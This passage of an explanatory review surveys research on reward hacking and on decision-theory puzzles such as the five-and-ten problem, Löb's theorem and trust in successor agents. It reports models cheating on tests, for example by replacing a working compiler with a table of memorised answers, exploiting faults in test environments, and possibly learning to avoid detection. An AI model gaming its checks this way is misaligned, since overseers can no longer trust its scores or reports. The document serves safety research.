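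Hacking learned on one task can also carry over to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) took models that had learned to hack in a simple number game and tested them on a separate set of programming problems. For the worst model, 14% of solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The rates were lower than on an easier set of problems, perhaps because hacks were harder to carry out.

Outsiders can usually compare only the finished versions of large commercial models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models office-like computing tasks that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or reading the answer from a stray file. Hacking rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, had a rate of 0.6%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was built from the same base but learned by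 reinforcement, had a rate of 13.9%. Because the two models' entire later training differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but models from three other companies showed the same tendency.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a conjecture to explain similar behaviour on science questions. If training rewards only the final answer, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and the model gets the same reward whether it derived the answer or searched for it. A training experiment could test this.

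### Longer tasks and more attempts

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, come closer to testing what extra search does to an agent after training. They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstated the software's quality.

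Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap grew with project size. Among the worst tenth of results, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap. For two of the three coding agents, the typical gap increased late in the search, and the worst cases often got worse. One search strategy kept the typical gap fairly flat.

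The clearest case involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Early in the search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden tests, which were the real measure of success. Later it produced a table of memorized answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure replaced the compiler with the table because the table had the higher visible score.

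Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Calling the whole gap reward hacking is hard to justify, since a programmer who tried honestly and failed would leave the same gap. It is still relevant to step 3, because nothing in a search guided by visible tests favors software that also works as a whole.

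Repeated attempts had a smaller effect in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass these tests, so any pass counts as cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks. It also raised the honest pass rate on the unaltered versions of those tasks from 80% to 83%.

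Whether a model cheats may depend more on failure than on the number of attempts. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used everyday stories of things going wrong to find a pattern of activity inside language models that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, the pattern grew stronger in the turns before a model cheated. Suppressing it moderately in one model reduced cheating, but suppressing it more made the model read failed tests as passes. In another model, the pattern was as strong in runs that ended in honest failure as in runs that ended in cheating, so it doesn't explain why only some failing runs end in cheating.

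These experiments vary the number of search steps or submissions, not how long a model reasons before it acts, so they provide little evidence about whether longer reasoning by itself increases reward hacking.

### More capable models

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a set of short programming puzzles. Newer Claude models, however, cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025) similarly reports that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, and Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models.

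Capability and hacking were loosely connected in Thaman's comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with a hacking rate of 0%, while o3 completed 87.9% with a hacking rate of 11.8%. What developers reward and discourage in training seems to affect hacking a great deal.

A low hacking rate may also depend on easy tasks. *EvilGenie* leaves open the possibility that hacking has only moved to harder problems, and some of Thaman's results support this. When he made the honest solution harder and left the available shortcuts alone, the rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable on its own, but the pattern across models is strong. A developer who had tested Opus 4.5 only on the standard tasks would have seen no hacking.

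By mid-2026, the problem was interfering with the measurement of capability. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defined cheating as trying to raise the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

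The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual rule, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

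The range shows how much a flawed score can overstate what a system can do, but it doesn't show that capability caused the cheating. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect the rate of cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would have to ask whether they had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

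### What reduces it

The simplest remedies change the task instead of the model. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring programs and checked intermediate steps. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% across the 13 models, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. He expects such measures to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

Instructions can have an even larger effect. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible puzzles from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification. The same wording reduced o3's cheating only to 33%. On the harder software tasks, letting the models hand the problem to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but also somewhat reduced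 honest performance.

GPT-5 was equally capable under both sets of instructions, so its search ability alone can't explain how often it cheated. When given a task, a trained model may follow habits from training, where the optimization took place, rather than try to maximize a score. A clear instruction can override some of those habits.

Better tests are a less dependable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap for a database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25. Developers can also change the training. Deng and colleagues used a handful of small training runs to predict when hacking would take over in other runs, with a typical error of 11%. When they used these predictions to choose the order of training problems, hacking took nearly twice as long to take over. The method works only for hacks that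 somebody can already detect.

### What this means for the argument

These results establish step 3 for scores. Optimization can find flaws that are rare at first and make them the usual outcome, and it can reduce true quality while the measured score continues to rise. Whether this happens within a given amount of optimization, and how soon, depends on the quality of the evaluator, the training method and the opportunities the task provides for exploiting flaws. More capable models do not always exploit flaws more.

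The experiments do not test step 4. In each of them, the score or the tests reward the wrong behaviour, and optimization favours that behaviour because it raises the score. A test of step 4 would use an agent with a correct score and a known fault in how it reasons about its own choices or its successors, and measure whether its decisions became worse with more computing time.

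## How a longer search for proofs can lead an agent to the worse option

Step 4 needs an agent that has the right goal but makes worse choices as it searches harder, and there is an example in mathematical logic. The agent is a small program whose only goal is to get the larger of two sums of money. It reasons from true axioms and makes no invalid inferences. It takes the larger sum when it has little time to search for proofs, but the smaller one when it has enough time.

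### The five-and-ten problem

The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe the choice with two programs. The universe, U, runs the agent, A, and returns the amount the agent took: 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. The agent has the full text of both programs, including its own, which a programming technique called quining makes possible. It then does the following:

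1. It searches, up to some limit, for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes $5.
3. If it reaches the limit without finding one, it takes $10.

After a short search, the agent takes the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant show that if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. This is surprising because one would expect even a long search to find no proof that taking the $5 pays more.

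The problem arises because the agent's logic counts "if X then Y" as true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. If the agent takes the $5, "A returns 10" is false. It is then true that if A returns 10 then U returns 0, and also true that if A returns 10 then U returns a million. Neither statement helps the agent choose between the bills. Demski and Garrabrant call the first one a spurious counterfactual, meaning that it makes an option look bad only because the agent is not going to take it.

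But the agent searches for proofs before it chooses, so how could it prove something that is true only because of its choice?

### Löb's theorem and the derivation

The answer is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about programs and proofs. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P itself:

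□(□P → P) → □P

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. By the theorem, a system that proved "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system therefore cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. This is also why an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

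For most statements, then, □P → P is out of the system's reach unless it can already prove P. The five-and-ten agent is different, because its program turns a proof of a certain statement into an action that makes the statement true. Let P be "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The derivation runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P within the agent's search limit.
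2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so the search finds at least one proof of a statement with x greater than y. It may find a different one first, but that makes no difference.
3. A therefore returns 5.
4. U then returns 5 too, so the first half of P is true.
5. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true, simply because its "if" part is false.
6. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The system can carry out lines 1 to 5 itself, because the text of both programs is available to it.
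7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. If the limit is high enough, the agent finds a proof and takes $5.

The fault in this example is in the agent's decision procedure, which treats the second half of P as a forecast of what would happen if the agent took $10. The reward is specified correctly, since U returns exactly the amount the agent takes and the agent wants the money. The agent also has a perfect model of its surroundings, its proof is valid, and P is true given what the agent goes on to do.

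### How much search is enough

Lines 2 and 8 need more care, because a reader might accept that P has a proof and still doubt that the agent would find it. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post by someone who had tried to follow the argument, objects that it conflates "P is provable" with "the agent finds a proof of P in a specific search". The post also suggests that line 3 may work only for an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement.

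For agents that check every proof up to some length, Critch's theorem closes the gap. Critch measures the length of a proof in characters, as one might measure a text file, and writes □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". An agent's search limit is part of its program, so P is really a different statement, P(k), for each limit k. In simplified form, the theorem is:

If the system proves that □_f(k) P(k) → P(k) for every k, then there is a number k̂ such that the system proves P(k) for every k greater than k̂.

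Here f(k) is the maximum length of the proofs that count. It has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, with an allowance for the extra characters needed to turn a proof into a statement about that proof. Critch expects this allowance to be modest in a well-designed theorem prover, roughly proportional to the proof's length. The five-and-ten agent checks proofs of up to k characters, so f(k) is k, which grows far faster than its logarithm. Lines 1 to 6 establish the theorem's premise, so P(k) is true for every limit k above k̂. The agent must then take $5, because if it took $10 it would get 10, not 0, and P(k) would be false.

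The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write the limit. Once the system has a general proof that covers every limit above k̂, it can prove the result for a particular limit by writing that number in at the end. A limit of a million takes about 20 binary digits and a limit of a trillion about 40. Raising the limit a millionfold therefore adds only a few dozen characters to the proof, give or take a constant factor, so the proof always fits once the limit is large enough.

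Critch shows that the threshold exists but does not calculate it. It may be far beyond the reach of any search that tries every possible text. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, and this proof would need many more characters than that. A real theorem prover would have to use shortcuts to get that far. It would then no longer check every proof up to a limit, and the objection in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* would partly apply again, because line 2 holds only if the agent can prove that its shortcuts would find a suitable proof whenever one existed.

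The theorem also shows that raising the search limit makes a new statement provable, rather than letting the agent reach a proof that a shorter search missed. Suppose an agent's limit is so low that it takes the $10. P(k) is false for this agent, because it takes the $10 and gets 10. If the axioms are sound, a false statement has no proof of any length, so even an outsider with unlimited computing power would not find the spurious proof about this agent. Raising the limit changes the agent's program and therefore the statement, which becomes both true and provable. Garrabrant's arithmetic about rare cases doesn't describe this. The agent's rule is flawed at every limit, but the misleading proof exists only when the limit is high enough for the agent to find it.

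A longer search can also lead to a better outcome, as Critch's main example shows. His FairBot plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program whose text it can read. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots with a high enough limit cooperate with each other. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by the bounded theorem there is such a proof. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. All of them either predicted that both would defect, as one might expect when each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, or reached the right answer by an invalid argument. In Critch's version of the game, each FairBot gets 2 by cooperating, instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. Nobody can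 exploit a FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

So the same logic, with the same shift from a short search to a long one, improves the outcome in one program and worsens it in the other, because their designers told them to do different things with a proof. FairBot is designed to cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation, so the statement that makes itself true is a good one. In the five-and-ten agent, the self-fulfilling statement is that $5 is better, which leads the agent to take the worse option.

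### Which designs fail

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent treats the bills differently, taking the $10 by default and the $5 when it finds a proof. They also consider an agent that searches for any proof about what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever action pays more according to the first proof it finds. This agent takes the $10, because the proof that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10 follows directly from the definition of U and is shorter than the spurious proof.

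This repair depends on the world being easy to predict. Suppose U pays the same amounts but uses a long calculation to determine the payment for taking the $10. A proof that works out this payment has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it relies only on the agent's not taking the $10. If the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is the shortest, and the agent takes the $5.

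Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on decision theory with several of the MIRI researchers, pointed out this danger in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory, which the agents in these examples were meant to formalize.) He worried that a designer might introduce the problem by accident, just by making the program look first at actions likely to have shorter proofs. If the long calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the other action because of a spurious proof. That action is now the right one, so anybody testing the agent would see correct behaviour.

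In Slepnev's main example, a second program gives the agent a proof that some action is best, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. The second program looks for a proof that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10. Slepnev concluded that such an agent can't safely rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. This gives some support to the comparison with hackers, which is otherwise weak for proof search, because someone who controls which theorems the agent sees can control its actions without telling it anything false.

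The order of the search matters even when its power is unlimited. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether any given statement has a proof. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from taking that action. Suppose it starts with a payoff of 5 for taking $5 and a payoff of 0 for taking $10. It can prove that if it takes the $5, it gets 5. If it could also prove that it won't take the $10, it could prove that if it takes the $10, it gets 0, and it would then take the $5. A proof that it won't take the $10 would therefore be self-fulfilling, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent takes the $5. If it instead starts with the highest conceivable payoff for each action, it takes the $10.

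Both agents have the same unlimited power to find out what is provable. Benson-Tilsen shows that starting from the top is the only search order in this model that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. He attributes the danger more to a particular kind of self-knowledge than to the amount of search. The damaging derivation works only because the agent knows the order of its own search, and can therefore move from "there is a proof" to "I will find that proof before any other".

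An agent can also avoid the problem by settling for a fixed standard instead of comparing actions, as Fallenstein (2013) observes in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. For example, it might take an action once it has proved that the action will bring in at least $7. Because the agent really does take that action, the "if" part of the statement it proved is true and cannot make the statement true by default. However, the designer has to know in advance what counts as good enough. With a standard of $3, the agent might take either bill.

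Fallenstein shows that the problem also affects realistic agents, which can seldom prove that any action is the best one. Such an agent might take a fallback option unless it can prove that another is better. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that taking it pays 1 and then take the $5, which makes the proof correct. The weakness comes from comparing an action with the alternatives it rules out, which most useful agents would have to do to some extent.

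### Uncertainty and forced exploration

A common reply is that no real agent can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail, for example. In Soares's model of the broom, the agent compares actions by their expected scores, E[U | a]. If the agent is certain that it won't take a, calculating this score involves dividing zero by zero, but even a small probability of taking a avoids the problem.

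Demski and Garrabrant answer that an expectation can be defined and still be absurd. Consider an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and there would be many other bad consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right path is worth 10, the left path is worth 5, and the damage would reduce the outcome's value by 100. Given that it goes right, the agent expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. The result is the same whether the cosmic ray has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion, because the calculation already assumes that the agent went right. If only this reasoning keeps the agent on the left path, it gets 5 less than it could every time.

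Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often still go through the whole spurious argument for the case in which it does.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of the same material, a reader proposed something stronger: the agent would choose a probability for each bill and never set either to zero. Suppose it had a proof that the $10 pays nothing, and so took it only with a tiny probability ε. It would expect to receive 5 − 5ε dollars on average, but would receive 5 + 5ε. The proof would be wrong, so no such proof could exist.

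Garrabrant replied that this is a grain of exploration rather than uncertainty, because the agent does sometimes take the $10. He also doubted that it would be enough. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same program and the same choice, and both get nothing if they take different bills. The agent has learned to disregard proofs about its own action, but not proofs about its surroundings, which include the twin. It can prove that the twin will do whatever it does, which makes $10 the better choice. It can also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes $5, in which case taking $10 would earn nothing. If the agent's rule is to take $5 when proofs conflict in this way, both take $5, and the proof about the twin is correct. The reader answered that if each program had a source of randomness, the agent could no longer prove that the two would act alike.

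Forcing the agent to take each action with some small probability helps. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration. If the agent plays similar games often enough, it will see for itself that the $10 bill is worth $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

Agents that don't search for proofs can also need exploration. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents that use a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims as if traders were betting on them in a market. A trader can bet that an action will turn out badly if the agent takes it. The bet lowers the agent's estimate of the action, so the agent avoids it and the bet is never settled. The trader loses no money and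 can make the same bet in the next round. Exploration prevents this because the agent sometimes takes the action anyway, which settles the bet.

Exploration has its own drawbacks. Garrabrant mentions that an agent that tries everything will eventually try something it can't undo, such as switching itself off. An action may also have different results when an agent takes it at random than when it takes it routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a candidate applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants somebody who would not steal even if they could get away with it, and is either a superb judge of character or able to read the candidate's program. A candidate who steals only in rare, random moments might still get the job, since the interviewer can't foresee the theft and may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. The candidate then learns from experience that stealing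 is profitable, which is true only when the theft is unpredictable. If it adopts stealing as its normal behaviour, the interviewer will notice and hire somebody else.

The security-guard case is a Newcomb-like problem, in which something in the world predicts or copies how the agent chooses. Exploration works for the plain five-and-ten problem, where nothing predicts or copies the agent.

### Playing chicken and the Troll Bridge

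The best-known repair for proof-based agents, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, prevents them from knowing what they will do. Before looking at any payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

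The threat works without the agent ever having to carry it out. If there were a proof that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would take the $10 and the proof would be wrong. Sound axioms don't prove false statements, so there is no such proof. The agent therefore can't prove that the $10 pays nothing either, because it could only prove that by first proving that it would not take the $10. The only remaining proofs about U are those that give the real payoffs, so the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen's rule of starting from the highest payoff works for much the same reason.

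He is not satisfied with the rule, even though his own result suggests that something like it may be unavoidable for agents that know every consequence of their axioms. Under the rule, the agent deliberately impairs its knowledge of itself, and nobody knows whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. In one framework, immediately taking any action that has probability zero might only raise the probability of such actions to an infinitesimal.

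Garrabrant points out a further problem when an agent's search is incomplete. The rule assumes that whenever the agent can prove a statement using "I take 5", it will also notice that it has proved "I take 5". An incomplete theorem prover might miss that sentence but prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the spurious argument.

The more serious challenge is a puzzle called the Troll Bridge, which Demski popularized and Sam Eisenstat worked out mathematically. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a stupid reason. Crossing safely is worth 10 to the agent, staying behind is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth -10. In the version relevant to playing chicken, the agent follows three rules. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. If it gives staying a probability of zero,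 it stays. Otherwise it does whatever has the higher expected value, and stays if there is a tie. The troll counts crossing because of the first rule as crossing for a stupid reason. The agent gives probability 1 to anything it can prove.

Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing leads to −10. Its expected value for crossing is then −10, which is worse than staying, so it would cross only because of the first rule. In that case, the troll would blow up the bridge and the agent would get −10. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The agent therefore becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, and it stays.

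This time the agent is making a mistake. If its logic is consistent, the first rule never applies, and an agent that crossed because it expected to gain would arrive safely. Caution doesn't explain its choice, because the proof would still work if the explosion took away a millionth of a point instead of 10. The agent would then give up a gain of 10 to avoid a trivial loss that it has no good reason to expect.

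Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. One action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other yields 5. The agent takes the first action only if it can prove that doing so yields 10. It can't, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Taking the 5 is therefore reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs. But the agent can also prove that the first action would have yielded 0, as if taking it would have made arithmetic inconsistent. This looks wrong, and the post traces it to a "causally backwards" step of inferring what must have caused the action, when the agent wanted to know what the action would cause.

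The post also gives a bounded version, in which the agent checks proofs of up to n characters. The misleading argument is only about log n characters long, while any proof that the first action yields 10 must be longer than n. As in the five-and-ten problem, the misleading argument becomes shorter relative to the agent's limit as that limit grows.

One commenter defended the agent at the bridge by explaining that it reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it had better not cross. This is a fair defence of an agent that acts only on proofs. The agent that uses probabilities is harder to defend, because it could weigh a small risk against a large gain and doesn't. A chess player makes a similar mistake if she sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects it because she thinks that only bad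 players give up their queen and that she would therefore bungle the moves that follow.

In one variant, the agent uses a logical inductor to learn from experience and occasionally explores. According to Demski, it may cross the bridge safely many times, for 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing for good. This is the closest example in this literature to the five-step argument, because an observer could not tell from the agent's long record of success how further reasoning would change its behavior. But Demski states the result without writing out a proof of it, so it deserves less confidence than the other examples.

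The Troll Bridge is a problem for the rule of playing chicken, but dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which arise in far more ordinary situations than the Troll Bridge. A better account of what would follow from an action the agent won't take might make the rule unnecessary, but nobody has a complete one.

### The gap between the example and real machines

In the five-and-ten problem, more search turns a right answer into a wrong one even though the agent's goal is correct. The agent searches for formal proofs about its own source code and acts on the first conditional statement it proves. Few people expect anyone to build such an agent. A system that learns by trial and error and never reasons about proofs of its own behaviour cannot be led to the wrong choice by Löb's theorem in this way, and it will cross the bridge if it starts out expecting the bridge to hold.

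Demski and Garrabrant discuss the example because it exposes a confusion about what it means to work out the consequences of an action. The confusion persists even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger pile of money. They say their reason for discussing it is not a fear that future machines will get into trouble by predicting their own choices.

Demski and Garrabrant also point out that people take the $10 without any trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 can still ask what would happen if she took the $5. If she thinks only about the bills, the answer is easy. If she also thinks about herself, she may reach a conclusion as odd as the agent's, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does her no harm, because the absurd belief is about the worse option and she is taking the better one. The agent in the example has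 an absurd belief about the $10, which keeps it from taking the $10 and finding out that the belief is false. Demski and Garrabrant think it would be hard for a person to get stuck this way, but they don't know what people do that prevents it.

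## Whether an agent can trust its successors and its own changes

When the five-and-ten agent takes the wrong bill, it loses only five dollars. A bad choice about its own program would do more lasting damage, because the new program makes all the later choices. This is a reason to think that flaws in a decision procedure matter mainly for agents that rewrite themselves or build their replacements. Soares and Fallenstein lean toward this view when they say that the effects of a self-made superintelligence depend entirely on the first agent's reasoning.

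Demski and Garrabrant think any agent that learns and makes long plans has this problem. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. Somebody driving to a new city, for example, plans the route but not every turn of the wheel, and relies on a later self to work out the rest. An agent that rewrites itself, however, can change far more at once.

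An agent uses its present decision procedure to estimate how well things would go under each proposed successor, then installs the one with the highest estimate. It may approve a faulty design because its test has the same fault. It may also copy the fault directly by reusing its own reasoning code. The fault can also grow. Suppose an agent underestimates the probability of rare accidents by a factor of ten, and a certain precaution lowers its score by 5 points but prevents an accident that would lower it by 1,000 and has a 1% chance of happening. The precaution saves 10 points on average, but the agent estimates that it saves only 1. It therefore prefers a successor that omits the precaution and is less careful than the agent itself.

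### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent might try to avoid such mistakes by demanding proof. Imagine one that runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that doing so is safe. It could hand the plant to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor opens a valve only if T proves that opening it is safe.
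2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every valve the successor opens is safe to open.

The first line follows from the successor's program, but the agent cannot prove the second. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that valve 7 is safe, then valve 7 is safe" only if T already proves that valve 7 is safe. The agent would have to find all the successor's proofs itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find more proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

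The agent could use a stronger logic than its successor. If it has T and an axiom stating that T is sound, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor lacks the axiom, so it can't approve another agent that uses T. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, can authorize ten generations of successors. Each generation has a weaker logic than the last, and the tenth, which has only T, can't approve a successor that uses T.

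The obstacle makes an agent too cautious, so it turns down good successors. The danger of approving bad ones arises when designers give an agent the second line as an axiom about its own full system. Such a system is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including that any valve and any successor is safe. An agent that searches only briefly might run the plant well for years without reaching the contradiction, but one that searches longer would find it and could then justify anything. The five-step argument requires this kind of flaw, which stays hidden under weak search and becomes decisive under strong search. However, logicians know how to recognize this flaw, and nobody would knowingly choose these axioms.

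### Trust without grounds

An agent could instead assume, without proof, that its later self will act well. This avoids the contradiction but leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button at least once, on any day it likes, and there is no penalty for waiting. It accepts any action that it expects to lead to a press. Tomorrow's self will have the same goal, and the agent trusts that self to achieve it, so waiting today seems acceptable. The agent reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. Each day it falsely believes that a later self will press it, but nothing that happens on any single day contradicts this belief.

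A deadline would solve the problem. If the button stops working after day 30, the agent can't leave the task for later on that day, so it presses, and its trust on the previous 29 days that the button would be pressed was justified. An agent that looks for the best option will also press today if waiting makes the press less valuable, for example if it is worth 10 today and at most 9.9 later. The paradox arises only in open-ended tasks, and it affects weak and strong agents alike, so it does not support the claim that more search makes such flaws worse.

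Demski and Garrabrant think a good theory of self-trust has to avoid both of these failures. When they wrote, the positive results covered only limited agents such as satisficers, which look for an option above a fixed threshold rather than the best one. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier reported partial solutions in toy models.

### What some agents would turn themselves into

Later work is mostly about a different question, whether an agent would want to change itself at all. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for participants from late 2024, Demski calls a design "no good" in some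 sense if an agent with that design would turn itself into something else. He says this test rules out most existing decision theories.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal consequences, but it fails on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an open box holds $1,000, and a very accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is already inside them, so it usually ends up with $1,000.

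If the predictor will study the agent's program next week, a rewrite today would affect the prediction, so by its own rule the agent should become one that takes only the closed box. But if the predictor studied an old copy of the program last week, a rewrite can't affect the prediction, and the agent sees no reason to give up the extra $1,000. It would therefore design a successor that takes one box when the prediction depends on the new program and both boxes when it depends on the old one. This successor does much better than the original in future encounters, but it still loses to any predictor that studied the program before the rewrite.

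The agent may not even need to rewrite itself. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy, Demski argued that a causal reasoner who learns from experience would come to take one box if the predictor were perfect, because none of its experiments could show that its choice had no influence on the box's contents. He conceded that this relies on contentious assumptions about how such an agent learns.

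A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions, has a different weakness, because it might build an unrestrained maximizer. Suppose it uses the top 1%, and 1 in 10,000 of the trusted actions is to write and run a program that maximizes the proxy without restraint. That action scores very high on the proxy, so it falls within the top 1%, and the quantilizer picks it with a probability of 1 in 100. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of picking it at least once is 63%. Building another quantilizer would score lower, because quantilizers give up some of the proxy score and restraint doesn't add to it.

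The quantilizer's guarantee still covers each decision, provided the designer included the harm such programs do when estimating the average error. But the permitted error adds up over many decisions, and the new program is under no limit. Demski suggests in *Seeking Collaborators* that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice for agents that cannot settle on exact probabilities, may help strategies like quantilization persist.

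### When an agent would leave itself alone

The positive results in *Understanding Trust* concern updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one test case, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average, half of $100 minus half of $10. Before the toss, a causal reasoner would willingly commit to paying, but if it hasn't committed and sees heads, it refuses because paying would now only lose it $10. An updateless agent pays even without a commitment, so it has nothing to gain from making one.

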